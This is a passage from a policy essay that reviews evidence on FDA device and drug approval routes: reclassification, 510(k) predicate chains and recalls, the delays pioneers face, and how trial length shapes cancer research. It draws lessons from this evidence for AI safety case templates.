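This fall is hard to interpret because manufacturers' injury reports entered the FDA's database in 1996, just as the first batch of devices moved to Class I. Recorded injuries increased everywhere, so the "fall" is largely a smaller rise than the controls had. Rogers therefore also looked at reports from hospitals and others, which had no such break, and these fell too. For the fifteen device types with usable procedure data, injuries per procedure fell at least as clearly as the raw counts. The improvement is therefore probably real, which is surprising because the FDA had just stopped checking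 these products before sale.

### Liability and maturity

Rogers's main explanation is legal liability. In the early 1990s, a maker whose device had FDA clearance could often use that clearance to defeat an injury claim. The maker of a Class I device had no clearance to cite, so it was easier to sue and had more reason to prevent injuries.

If liability drove the safety gains, large firms should have improved most, because bankruptcy shields small ones. Among the largest listed firms, the probability of at least one safety patent did rise by more than 150%, and serious injuries fell more than at small firms. By 2015, courts had removed the defence for most Class II devices, so moving that year's batch to Class I changed liability little. Injuries and recalls did not change, which fits the same explanation.

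The timing weakens this account somewhat. The Supreme Court cut back the defence in *Medtronic v. Lohr* in 1996, the same year the first batch of devices moved to Class I, so makers might have faced much of the extra liability even if their devices had stayed in Class II. The 2015 result shows that dropping the comparison did no detectable harm to safety, but it is less clear that dropping it in the 1990s brought the benefit.

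For AI, the liability argument implies that the legal effect of an approved safety case may matter as much as its contents. If approval protects a developer from lawsuits, the developer has less reason to do anything the template omits. Rogers proposes requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake would monitor companies that lawsuits can't deter.

The other explanation is the maturity of the device type. When a type is new, nobody knows all the ways it can fail, and a clinical trial may be the first place a fault appears. Decades later, engineers have seen most of the faults and written standards to prevent them. Rogers estimated how reclassifying each device type affected the share of injury reports that were serious, and plotted the estimates against the type's age. That share depends less on how widely people use the device than the number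 of reports does. For moves to Class II, reclassifying a type younger than about 30 years was associated with a larger serious share, and reclassifying an older one with a smaller share. For moves to Class I, the association changed direction at about 63 years.

These ages are rough estimates. The 30-year figure rests on 25 device types, and the slope behind the 63-year figure is only borderline significant. Still, the pattern matters for AI, because no current frontier model design is close to 30 years old. Calendar age is only a proxy for knowledge of how a product fails, and developers who recorded failures carefully could perhaps gain that knowledge sooner. But if the lighter 510(k) route was safe for established devices because they were mature, its success with them is a poor reason to adopt a light template for a young technology.

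### What the 510(k) route costs

The $24 million that Rogers cites for the 510(k) route comes from a survey by Makower and colleagues. Companies in the survey reported spending an average of $31 million to bring a 510(k) product from concept to clearance, including $24 million on activities that depended on or related to the FDA. For a product that needed premarket approval, the average was $94 million, including $75 million on FDA-related activities. On these numbers, a move from Class III to Class II saves a firm about $51 million in FDA-related spending.

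The survey's backers had a stake in its results. A manufacturers' association and the National Venture Capital Association supported it, and its lead author ran a device development company and was a partner in a venture fund. The associations recruited most of the companies. The 204 that took part were about a fifth of those the survey was meant to cover. Firms with a grievance had the most reason to answer, although some said they stayed away for fear of retribution from the FDA. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the arithmetic but did not assess the method. In FDAnews' *FDA Slams Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation* (2010), an agency spokesman called the survey's comparison with Europe "apples to oranges," because companies approach the FDA earlier in development than they approach European reviewers.

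The larger problem with applying the $24 million figure to templates is that it includes clinical studies, which most 510(k) applicants never run. Makower and colleagues multiplied companies' estimates of how many months each stage took by their estimates of monthly spending, and they counted these studies among the stages they attributed to the FDA. They acknowledge that the firms that responded were probably those with innovative products that needed clinical data. A responsible company would also have needed to do some of that testing without a regulator.

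Companies in the survey put the cost of the 510(k) process at a little over $520,000 a month, and clearance took an average of ten months from first filing, so the process alone cost roughly $5 million. Most of the $24 million therefore went on earlier work, chiefly trials and preparations for them. A standard format could reduce the $5 million, but it would save much of the rest only if it also changed how much testing the regulator required.

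### The price of going first

Rogers compared routes, but firms on the same route can also fare differently. The economist Ariel Stern, in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), compared the first device in each new high-risk category with the devices that followed it. The pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review, or about 28 months compared with about 21 for the followers.

High-risk devices generally need approval on their own evidence, so no rule required the followers to resemble the pioneer, but they were still approved faster. This is relevant to the expected template because reviewers seem to handle a second product of a kind more quickly than the first, even without a formal comparison.

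Stern found that approval times had little to do with technological novelty, although new technology might be expected to take longer to understand. She distinguished uncertainty about new technology from a second kind, which *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* summarizes as a lack of guidance about the content and format of an application. An applicant with a well-understood device may still not know which trials the agency wants or how to present them.

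Published guidelines, by contrast, shortened approval times meaningfully, but the abstract of Stern's paper specifies *objective* guidelines. *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?*, a study of nanomedicine, found that uncertainty around a 2007 FDA report on the agency's approach to the field slowed the move from research to applications, especially for emerging topics. A document that signals a regulator's interest without settling what firms must submit may therefore slow innovation.

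This is some of the best evidence in favour of templates. If much of the delay comes from firms not knowing what to submit, a regulator can remove that delay by telling them, without reducing safety. But guidance written for one type of device helps only later firms with devices of that type, and the first firm with another new type would still have to find out what the agency wanted. A template for AI would avoid some of this problem if it specified how to present evidence for any design, such as how to report a failed test or justify a substitute for a test that nobody can run. If it assumed a particular design, it would speed up only the firms using that design.

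Small firms were less likely to be pioneers. Stern considers this consistent with delay costing relatively more for firms that are short of money. This is only a correlation, and small firms might avoid pioneering because the research itself is expensive. But if delay does deter them, a regulator could have many small entrants and still lose most of the unfamiliar designs they might have brought.

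Stern put the cost of the extra 7.2 months at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. In *Study*, the trade journalist Fink Densford gives the cost of the delay as $6.7 million and the average total as $94 million. That total matches the Makower average, so the percentage appears to have the same weaknesses as that survey. The length of the delay does not, because Stern took it from three decades of FDA records.

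Drugs show no such penalty. Densford reports that the first drug of a kind wins approval 1 to 2% faster than its followers. Stern, quoted in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, attributes this to drugs being a fairly homogeneous category with decades of regulation behind them. Even when a drug's chemistry is new, its maker already knows what the application should look like. AI systems are more like devices, since a chatbot and a team of software agents may need quite different evidence.

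### What testing is worth to buyers

Review also has value to buyers, which Grennan and Town estimated by comparing American and European rules for coronary stents. Europe had far more stent models, and those approved in both regions arrived there ten months earlier. But the additional choice mattered less than the difference in numbers might suggest, because the models that never reached the United States, about 81% of those sold in Europe, made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used.

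Doctors also knew less about the stents sold only in Europe. Researchers had published a clinical trial for 20% of them, compared with 85% of FDA-approved stents. The trials for FDA-approved stents enrolled 4.7 times as many patients, and recruiting them took about nine additional months.

To value this information, Grennan and Town built a model of doctors who prefer better stents but dislike uncertainty, and fitted it to monthly prices and purchases at hospitals. European doctors benefited from American testing rules because they read the results of American trials. If the United States had required only as much testing as Europe, welfare in the European market would have fallen by 6.4%. Europe could have raised the total benefit from stents by 3 to 7% with longer trials of its own. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best policy in the model.

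These results can be reconciled with Rogers's because the products differ. Stents are high-risk implants, and each new model raised questions about how well it would work. The FDA reclassified devices when it judged that it would learn little more from heavy review. Trials are worth their cost while they produce information that buyers can't get elsewhere, which tends to be early in a technology's life.

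Grennan and Town also found that the benefit European buyers got from stents grew by 10% between 2004 and 2013 because they had more products to choose from, not because new products were better on average. These products may not have differed much in construction, but the finding suggests that a regulator who admits only the products with the highest average scores could deprive buyers of some of this benefit.

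The study can't show what a looser safety standard would do, because the two regions had different requirements for proving that a stent worked, not for proving that it was safe. Grennan and Town also did not examine early research, where a firm might abandon an unusual idea long before any trial.

They did find that hospitals learned practically nothing from using stents, because nobody systematically recorded which patient had received which stent and what happened next. If monitoring after sale had been as informative as trials and had cost nothing extra, welfare would have risen by 15 to 18%, more than from any change in testing before sale. That assumption is extreme, but software developers can record failures more easily than a hospital can follow a patient for years, so an AI safety case could plausibly require less evidence before release if it required good evidence afterwards.

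In 2017 Europe tightened its rules, requiring makers of high-risk devices to collect more data before and after sale, a change that Grennan and Town's estimates broadly support. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the newer system, the evidence that delays under the new rules reduced innovation came largely from manufacturers' own reports until 2026. A model published that year estimates that three extra years of patent-like protection for high-risk devices, to make up for time lost in assessment, would raise development effort for the European market by about 13%. Waiting longer for assessment delays a product without giving doctors more information about it, as a longer trial would.

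## Family trees of devices approved by comparison

Rogers found that more firms entered a market once they could compare their device with an existing one instead of running trials. Those entry counts can't show what happens over decades as makers cite devices that were themselves cleared by comparison with older ones. Several research teams have traced these chains of citations through FDA records. Their results help show whether approval by comparison makes designs more alike and whether it passes faults from one product to the next.

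### How a device becomes equivalent to another

FDA staff describe the procedure in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The maker first states the device's intended use, meaning its general purpose, and its indications for use, meaning the condition and the patients it is for. It then looks for a predicate, which determines the new device's class, the special controls it must meet and the safety information the FDA will expect. A maker that is unsure can ask the agency before applying.

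The maker of a program that highlights possible tumours on scans would then compare the program's design, performance and labelling with those of the predicate and explain the differences. It would also test the program, ideally on scans from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. If the FDA agrees that the two devices are substantially equivalent, it clears the program for sale, and later applicants can cite the program as a predicate.

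Clearance therefore means that a device is no less safe and effective than its predicate, which may provide little assurance. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) points out that many predicates were never assessed for safety and effectiveness. The chains of predicates go back to devices sold before 1976, when the law did not yet require makers to prove either.

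A long chain also has a logical weakness. If C is no less safe than B, and B is no less safe than A, then C is no less safe than A, but the same reasoning doesn't hold for "similar enough." If each device kept 90% of its predicate's features, then after seven steps the newest device would share only about 48% with the first. Reviewers partly infer safety from similarity, so what they know about the first device becomes less and less useful for judging its descendants unless someone runs new tests along the way.

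### Meshes, and a wider tree

Surgeons use mesh to support weakened tissue, and every surgical mesh on the US market came through the 510(k) route. In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) traced the predicates of all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015, then those devices' predicates, and so on until the records ran out.

Meshes typically cited a single predicate but had a median of 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations, and one had 165. Of the 74 meshes whose makers named a predicate, 52 descended from products sold before 1976. There were only six of these founders, and one, Mersilene Mesh, had 183 descendants. Zargar and Carr also report that 97% of the ancestral devices descend from the six founders, but that figure appears to add together separate counts for each founder, so it probably counts a mesh with two founders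 twice.

The six founders are weak evidence that designs narrowed, because any family tree gets narrower towards the past and, as Zargar and Carr note, there were fewer devices on the market then. The meshes with more than 100 descendants include a tissue graft as well as meshes made of polypropylene, polyglycolic acid and Gore-Tex, so the comparison did not limit makers to one material. But it did let them build on very little evidence, as the FDA's public records contain no clinical data for any of the 11 most prolific ancestors that Zargar and Carr examined.

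Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, traced a much larger tree, starting from 2,721 devices of all kinds that the FDA cleared in 2020 and reaching 10,576 in total. To measure resemblance, Pai trained software to turn the text of each device's summary into a list of 500 numbers representing its meaning. The similarity of two devices with lists A and B is the cosine of the angle between them:

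similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

Nearly identical descriptions score close to 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. The average similarity between new devices and their predicates changed little after 2003, which suggests that the FDA did not become noticeably stricter or looser about how closely a device must resemble its predicate. However, the measure compares wording, and applicants have an incentive to describe an unusual device in its predicate's words.

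Similarity also varies widely around the average. One device for giving patients nitric oxide was the direct predicate for 11 others, whose similarity to it ranged from 0.08 to 0.83. The lowest score could reflect either a very different device or a summary written in a different style.

### AI devices and the pull towards the familiar

AI-enabled medical devices are a useful test because the technology is new and changes quickly. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) examined all 168 such devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. Of these, 159 took the 510(k) route, and the nine with no predicate took the De Novo route.

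The makers cited 141 different main predicates, and only 14 of those (9.9%) supported more than one of the 2024 devices. Almarie and colleagues covered one year's devices and went back only one generation, so the devices may be less diverse than these figures suggest. The meshes, too, usually cited one fairly recent predicate each, and their shared ancestry appeared only further back.

Of the 141 predicates, 50 did not use machine learning, according to the FDA's list of devices that do. In those cases the agency accepted machine-learning software as equivalent to a conventional product. A rule that requires similarity to an older product can evidently admit a new technology if the new product does a familiar job. But the older product's record provides little evidence of how machine learning fails, such as by performing poorly on patients unlike those in the training data.

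The 510(k) route was also faster, with a median of 151 days from submission to clearance compared with 372 days for De Novo devices. Almarie and colleagues think that shorter reviews and lower demands for evidence probably encourage makers to choose it. But part of the seven-month gap probably comes from the novelty of De Novo devices, which are by definition unfamiliar and require the FDA to write a new classification for each. Stern found that pioneers waited longer even among high-risk devices, where followers did not have to prove resemblance. The comparison also includes only nine De Novo devices.

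A maker whose product falls between the two routes can drop an unusual function so that a predicate fits, which makes products more alike. Or it can keep the function and present it as a small variation, which preserves variety but gives the reviewer a less informative comparison. The non-AI predicates suggest that makers commonly keep the function. Nobody knows how often they drop one, because a function dropped before the application doesn't appear in any family tree.

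### Predicate creep and the surgical robot

In what critics call predicate creep, a series of modest changes, each acceptable when compared with the previous device, can produce a device very different from the original without anyone having reviewed the total change.

In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) looked for predicate creep in the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. The surgeon sits at a console and controls robotic arms that operate through small incisions. Comparing the engineering of every ancestor would have taken a long time, and much of the information isn't public, so they used the FDA's product codes, which group devices with the same intended use and technology. A new code along the chain of ancestors suggests an important change.

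Researchers found 50 devices under 15 different codes in the robot's family tree. The older ones include probes that freeze tissue, ultrasonic cutters, forceps and even a surgical sponge. The robot combined most of their functions in one computer-controlled system. Its makers could point to a precedent for each function, although none of the older instruments resembled the whole machine.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the similarity claim, because a route that rewards resemblance led to a new kind of surgery. Lefkovich and Rothenberg argue that some creep is necessary, since firms that could only submit identical devices could not innovate. They did not test whether creep made the robot less safe. They note that the da Vinci had been on the market for over 15 years without a major recall, although their table lists 24 recalls of the Si model in the FDA's middle category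 of severity. They also could not tell whether a product code changed for technical or administrative reasons.

Intuitive Surgical, the robot's manufacturer, made 20 of the devices in the tree, counting the Si. Lefkovich and Rothenberg suggest that a company could seek clearance for "step" devices mainly to use them as predicates for a more novel device. Each step takes time and money, so this route favours a firm that already sells products. But a rival could then cite the finished robot as a predicate without paying for the steps. Lefkovich and Rothenberg attribute the lack of a strong competitor to Intuitive's patents, not to the FDA.

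They propose identifying the points where a device departs sharply from its closest predicate and requiring evidence about the whole device there, such as a small clinical trial. The same idea could work for AI. A developer that argues only that each model is no riskier than the last is also building a chain of comparisons, and a regulator could require a new safety case when a model combines abilities that no earlier case covered together.

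In September 2026, 17 years after clearing the Si, the FDA published draft guidance on applications for surgical robots. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the agency also planned a workshop on how to evaluate robots that can act autonomously or that surgeons operate remotely.

### Whether faults pass down the chain

The best-known failure is the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008, and Ardaugh and colleagues counted 95 devices in its ancestry. According to Lefkovich and Rothenberg, the implant combined three characteristics, which its maker justified by comparison with different predicates. Each had a record of safe use, but nobody ran a clinical trial of the combination. The implant turned out to shed particles, and the manufacturer recalled it.

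On this account, the hip's fault came from combining acceptable parts rather than from any one ancestor, so a ban on citing faulty predicates would not have prevented it. The FDA has since stopped accepting split predicates, where an applicant takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another. That removes one way to make a large leap, but Lefkovich and Rothenberg found that most of the leaps in the robot's ancestry relied on several intermediate devices.

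The hip also reached patients through a gap in enforcement. Congress meant Class III devices, including metal-on-metal hips, to go through premarket approval. In 1990 it told the FDA to schedule the change, but the agency still had not finished by December 2012, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that the FDA cleared 228 Class III submissions through the 510(k) route between 2003 and 2007. The case therefore shows what comparison can miss in a high-risk implant, but it is weaker evidence about the moderate-risk devices that the route is for.

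The Institute of Medicine, an advisory body to the US government, had already reviewed the whole route in 2011, in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*. It concluded that a process based on comparison could not establish that a device was safe and effective. It advised the FDA to design a replacement instead of repairing the process, but the FDA kept the route.

Meshes are a clearer example of how devices might inherit flaws. Zargar and Carr found three in the family tree that manufacturers had recalled because flaws in design or materials caused serious injuries. The three were on sale for three to five years before the recalls, long enough for other makers to cite them. Twelve of the 74 recent meshes (16%) descended from at least one of the three, on average three generations later. But they traced claims of equivalence, not the faulty parts, and could not say how many of the twelve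 shared the flaw.

Two studies in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023 looked for the pattern across all types of device. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) started with 156 devices that were subject to a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the most serious kind of recall and means a high probability of serious harm or death. Of the 127 devices with identifiable predicates, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices with such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

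The difference is large, but a shared recall does not necessarily mean that one device's fault was copied from the other. For example, a company may cite its own earlier model and then recall both because of a poor supplier. Some kinds of device also fail more often than others, and matching may not fully account for this.

The University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* describes the other study, led by Alexander Everhart. Everhart's team started from all the devices they could analyse, recalled or not. Of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, manufacturers recalled 11.4%. Devices that cited three or more predicates under recall at the time were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled, a relative increase of about 81%.

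Only 0.8% of devices cited three or more recalled predicates, and 94% cited none. Even if the recalled predicates caused the whole increase, they would account for roughly 26 of the 4,007 recalls. This estimate leaves out devices with one or two recalled predicates, and Everhart's team counted less serious recalls as well as Class I. Still, it suggests that inherited faults are a serious danger for a small group of devices but a minor cause of recalls overall.

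Everhart's team also found more recalls among devices that cited more predicates or newer ones. The first result fits the hip case, where the danger came from a new combination. The second is a concern for AI, because the AI devices of 2024 cited predicates that had been on the market for a median of only 2.2 years. A maker who cites such a young device may be relying on it before its faults have come to light.

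Some of those faults emerge quickly. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices, a median of 1.2 years after authorization. Many early failures would therefore appear before another firm cited the device, although slower ones would not yet have appeared in recently authorized devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that most of the recalls involved devices without clinical validation. One of its proposals is a clearance that lapses unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data, which would stop firms from gaining approval by comparison with an untested device.

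Replacing comparison with full approval would not obviously reduce recalls. Rita Redberg, the senior author of the hip article, called for both premarket approval and randomized trials for high-risk implants, according to UCSF (2013). But Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* that devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices, most likely because the riskiest products go through premarket approval. Most recalled devices came through the 510(k) route, but this does not prove that comparison is at fault, because most devices overall came that way.

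### Routes for novelty and for updates

Before the De Novo route existed, a device with no predicate fell into Class III by default, even if its risk was modest. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new device type with published special controls, which also apply to later devices of that type. Petrick and colleagues cite software that helps doctors find lesions during a colonoscopy as an example.

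How much room a new device category leaves for novelty depends partly on how broadly the FDA defines it. The colonoscopy category covers one task. The first AI product for digital pathology led to a category for software that gives users information about clinically important areas of an image, which leaves later designers far more freedom. An AI regulator that turned its first unusual safety case into a template would also have to decide how broadly the template should apply.

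The AI devices of 2024 cited 141 predicates, only four of which had come directly from the De Novo route. This count understates the route's influence, since other predicates may descend from De Novo devices further back. Every nitric oxide delivery device on sale when Pai made the tree descended from a single product that later received De Novo status. Its maker had recalled that product over design flaws. The De Novo route can therefore create a family of devices that all depend on one original product.

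The FDA has also tried to loosen the comparison through its Safety and Performance Based Pathway, which emphasizes agreed technical standards over direct comparison with a predicate, as Citeline's *Standards, Not Predicates Emphasized In Finalized Alternative 510(k) Pathway* explains. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, expected it to become the "pathway of choice" for many companies, according to Citeline's *A No-Predicate 510(k) Future*. That has not happened among AI devices. The pathway is an extension of the abbreviated 510(k), and in 2024 only two of the 159 cleared AI devices used the abbreviated 510(k). Such standards are hard to write for a young technology, so the pathway may be least useful where designs vary most.

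Developers can improve AI software every few weeks, but a new application for each change would take months. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker describe future changes in its original application. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the agency's August 2025 guidance allows these plans on the 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval routes and sets out which modifications still require a new application.

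In 2024, before that guidance was final, 28 of the 168 AI devices (16.7%) had a plan. About 24% of devices from American firms included one, compared with about 11% of those from foreign firms. Almarie and colleagues took the low uptake as a sign that manufacturers were unsure what the FDA expected. Clearer guidance may have raised uptake since.

These plans cover changes the maker can foresee, so they help a firm refine a design more than adopt a new one. They also make an existing authorization more valuable, because its owner can keep improving the product while an entrant waits for a first decision. But an entrant can include a plan in its first application and have the same freedom once authorized.

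### Policy on predicates in 2026

FDA rules still allow manufacturers to cite a predicate that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled. Joseph Ross, one of Kadakia's co-authors, said Congress must act to close this loophole (Medical Xpress, 2023). The FDA can still advise against the practice. In 2023 it published three draft guidances on the 510(k) route, covering the choice of predicate, the use of clinical data and the testing of implants (MedTech Dive). The first advises manufacturers to avoid predicates with known safety problems or design-related recalls, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *CDRH Looks Ahead With FY 2025 Proposed Guidance Agenda*.

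None of the three was a priority for the following years. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists them only as "under construction". RAPS (2025) reported in December 2025 that industry commenters, including the trade group AdvaMed and the manufacturer Abbott, called the drafts overly broad and wanted the FDA to drop guidances from the list. Established firms' opposition to stricter rules on predicates is telling, because they would have had some reason to welcome tighter comparison if it mainly kept out their competitors. But large firms also file many applications and would bear much of the extra work.

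The FDA has removed the comparison altogether for some low-risk products. In June 2026 it stopped requiring 510(k) applications for thirteen product codes, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Rogers's findings on earlier exemptions suggest that this could bring in new firms.

The FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include final guidance on applications and updates for AI-enabled devices and a first draft of guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In August 2026 it also asked for comments on a "competency-based approach" to devices that use generative AI (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). If the FDA judged such a device by its demonstrated competence, a maker with an unusual design might not need to show that it resembles an earlier one. The agency would then have to decide which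 competences to test, and a test written around today's chatbots could also favour familiar designs.

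## Statistical studies of drug approval

The FDA asks for much the same kind of proof for every new drug, namely trials in a set order whose results it has agreed to accept as evidence. The developer doesn't have to find an older drug that resembles the new one. These rules standardize the evidence and leave the design to the developer. A safety case template could likewise fix the tests and the way to report them while letting developers build the system however they liked.

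### One drug through the steps

Enflonsia is an antibody from Merck that protects infants against RSV, a virus that infects the lungs. Laboratory work on such a product can take as long as six years, according to ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025). The company then asks the FDA for permission to begin trials in people. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual order: phase I trials test safety and dosage, larger phase II trials look for efficacy and side effects, and still larger phase III trials test both. Finally, the company submits its results and applies to sell the drug. For Enflonsia, testing took 2,713 days (about seven and a half years) and the FDA's review took 243 days (eight months), according to PolicyRisk's summary of the official notice (2026).

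None of these steps requires the product to be an antibody. A vaccine for pregnant women protects their babies from RSV in a different way, but its maker must also show that fewer babies fall ill. The outcome a trial measures is called its endpoint, and drugs of any design can compete on the same endpoint.

Testing took up more than nine-tenths of Enflonsia's wait. Most statistical studies of entry cover the rest, which is the time an application spends under review.

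### Which firms wait less

Olson (1997), in *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval*, studied applications that the FDA reviewed between 1990 and 1992. After allowing for differences between the drugs, she found that the FDA approved drugs faster for firms that spent heavily on research and for firms that were less diversified. Her explanation is that reviewers can't see how careful a firm has been, so they judge by traits like these.

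*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) analyzes 766 new drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000, using duration models, which estimate how each trait of a firm lengthens or shortens the wait for approval. A firm with $5.8 billion in yearly sales could expect approval about two months sooner than one with $2.1 billion. Experience with the FDA also helped, as a firm with 30 earlier submissions waited 15 to 18 months less than a firm with one.

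The study attributes 30 to 55% of the large firms' advantage to the FDA's familiarity with them. Lobbying and other signs of political clout made no consistent difference. Carpenter's model of an unbiased regulator had predicted roughly this. The study also included drugs that the FDA had not approved. Leaving these out, as earlier researchers had done, would have hidden more than half of the effect of firm size.

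Some of the advantage may be deserved. About a quarter of the smallest firms' drugs never won approval, and if those were weaker drugs, a careful agency would take longer to review them. But *Arbiter of science* (2012), which covers 839 drugs approved between 1990 and 2004, suggests that reputation also matters. Firms with high scientific standing got faster approvals, and standing in an unrelated field helped more than standing in the drug's own field, which would be odd if reviewers were judging only expertise.

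It isn't clear how much of this still holds. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers. In *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms*, Olson (2000) found that differences between firms affected reviews less after the fees began, but Carpenter and colleagues found that larger firms had almost the same advantage before and after. Reviews have also become shorter. Berndt, Gottschalk and Philipson report that the typical approval time fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002, and they credit the fees with about two-thirds of the fall. The FDA's standard review now takes ten months, so a gap of 15 to 18 months is hard to imagine unless the agency sends an application back.

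All of these studies leave out the firms that never applied. Carpenter and colleagues cite earlier economists who argued that the 1962 law requiring proof of effectiveness made the drug industry less productive, especially its smaller firms. If that is right, the cost of the trials did more to keep entrants out than any favouritism in the review.

### First drugs and first devices

Drugs that enter a market early also tend to be approved faster. Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, ranked 1,080 new drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 by the order in which they entered the market for a disease. A one-standard-deviation rise in the logarithm of that order added 3.6 months to the expected approval time. The pattern depended much more on the disease than on the firm, which counts against the theory that producers had captured the agency.

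Carpenter and colleagues favor pressure from patients as the explanation. Before a disease has any treatment, patients and their advocates press the FDA hard. Once the agency approves a first drug, many of them have a treatment and the pressure drops. They give the example of AIDS, where fundraising and campaigning for approvals waned after the FDA approved AZT in 1987. Later drugs were arguably better but took longer to approve, at least until 1992.

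Later drugs also face more comparisons. UT Austin's *Old Drug Standards Delay New Drug Approvals* (2020) describes a study by Francisco Polidoro of 291 drugs approved over 35 years. Over half of the new drugs took more than 20 months to approve when the FDA had more information about existing drugs for the same condition, compared with 20% when it had less.

Stern found that pioneers wait longer than later entrants for approval of medical devices, probably because they don't know what to submit. The maker of a first drug doesn't have this problem, so it benefits fully from patients' pressure for quick approval.

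If regulators settled what form the evidence for AI should take, the penalty for being first to seek approval should shrink. But later entrants might then face a penalty, because each accepted case would give reviewers another point of comparison. That would hurt an entrant with a better product in an established market. In the 2010 paper's model, later entrants face slower approval even when they improve on what is already for sale.

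### Patients whose trials take too long

An evidence standard can also change what firms choose to develop, and the best measurement of this effect comes from cancer drugs. To be approved, a cancer drug usually has to lengthen patients' lives, so a trial lasts until enough patients have died for researchers to see a difference. Trials therefore take longer when patients normally survive for many years.

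*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) illustrates this with two prostate cancer trials published in the same year. A company paid for a trial of patients whose cancer had spread, which followed them for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in all. The National Cancer Institute, a government body, paid for a trial of patients whose cancer had not spread, which followed them for 9.1 years and took 18 years in all.

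A US patent lasts 20 years and usually starts when a company discovers the drug, so a long trial uses up most of the time in which the company could sell without competition. Companies can apply for a patent extension to recover some of that time. Merck has applied for 955 extra days on its Enflonsia patent, just under a third of the time the drug spent in testing and review. Managers' impatience may also play a part, and the study can't measure how much each cause contributes.

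To see whether research follows the length of trials, Budish and colleagues matched a register of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records. They divided patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer and estimated:

expected number of trials = exp(α + β × five-year survival rate + controls)

A group whose survival rate was ten percentage points higher had about 8.7% fewer trials (β = −0.87). Patients whose cancer had spread, about 10% of whom live five years, were eligible for nearly 12,000 trials. Patients with localized cancer, about 70% of whom live that long, were eligible for about 6,000. Only 523 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

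Early cancers may be harder to treat, or patients with little time left may be more willing to pay. The paper tests these explanations using surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. In leukaemia, for example, doctors can tell from blood counts whether a patient is in remission, and the FDA accepts remission as grounds for approval. In the paper's sample of approved drugs, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on a surrogate, compared with 53% of those for other cancers.

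Blood cancer trials can use a surrogate outcome instead of waiting to see how long patients live, and they showed no bias against patients who live longer. A survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 11% fewer trials for other cancers but about 12% more for blood cancers. Overall, blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, or between 59 and 78% more after adjusting for market size. The two kinds of cancer had similar numbers of trials where patients die quickly and a surrogate saves little time, which makes it less likely that the gap exists simply because blood cancers are easier to study.

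Even a government without patents to worry about would prefer quick results, so it also matters who funded the trials. The same ten-point rise in survival was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Of roughly 120 trials longer than 20 years with a known sponsor, essentially all had public funding. The FDA had approved six drugs to prevent cancer, and each approval relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

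Budish and colleagues then estimated how many years of life were lost because of the missing research. For each of the other cancers, they calculated how much survival would have risen between 1973 and 2003 if it had improved as it did for blood cancers with the same starting point. The average shortfall was 13.2 percentage points. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, this meant about 890,000 lost years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 per year of life. They call this a rough calculation. It estimates what shorter trials could achieve rather than how far firms fall short of the best choice, and it assumes that other cancers have surrogates as reliable as blood counts.

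This is unusually good evidence for the safety claim, that a standard can shut out innovations that would have saved lives. No rule required companies to avoid early cancers, and the FDA would have approved a drug that worked. If safety cases required years of incident data, AI developers could similarly be drawn towards hazards whose absence they can show quickly. They would be under time pressure because their systems become obsolete, much as drug companies are because their patents expire.

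### Surrogates that mislead

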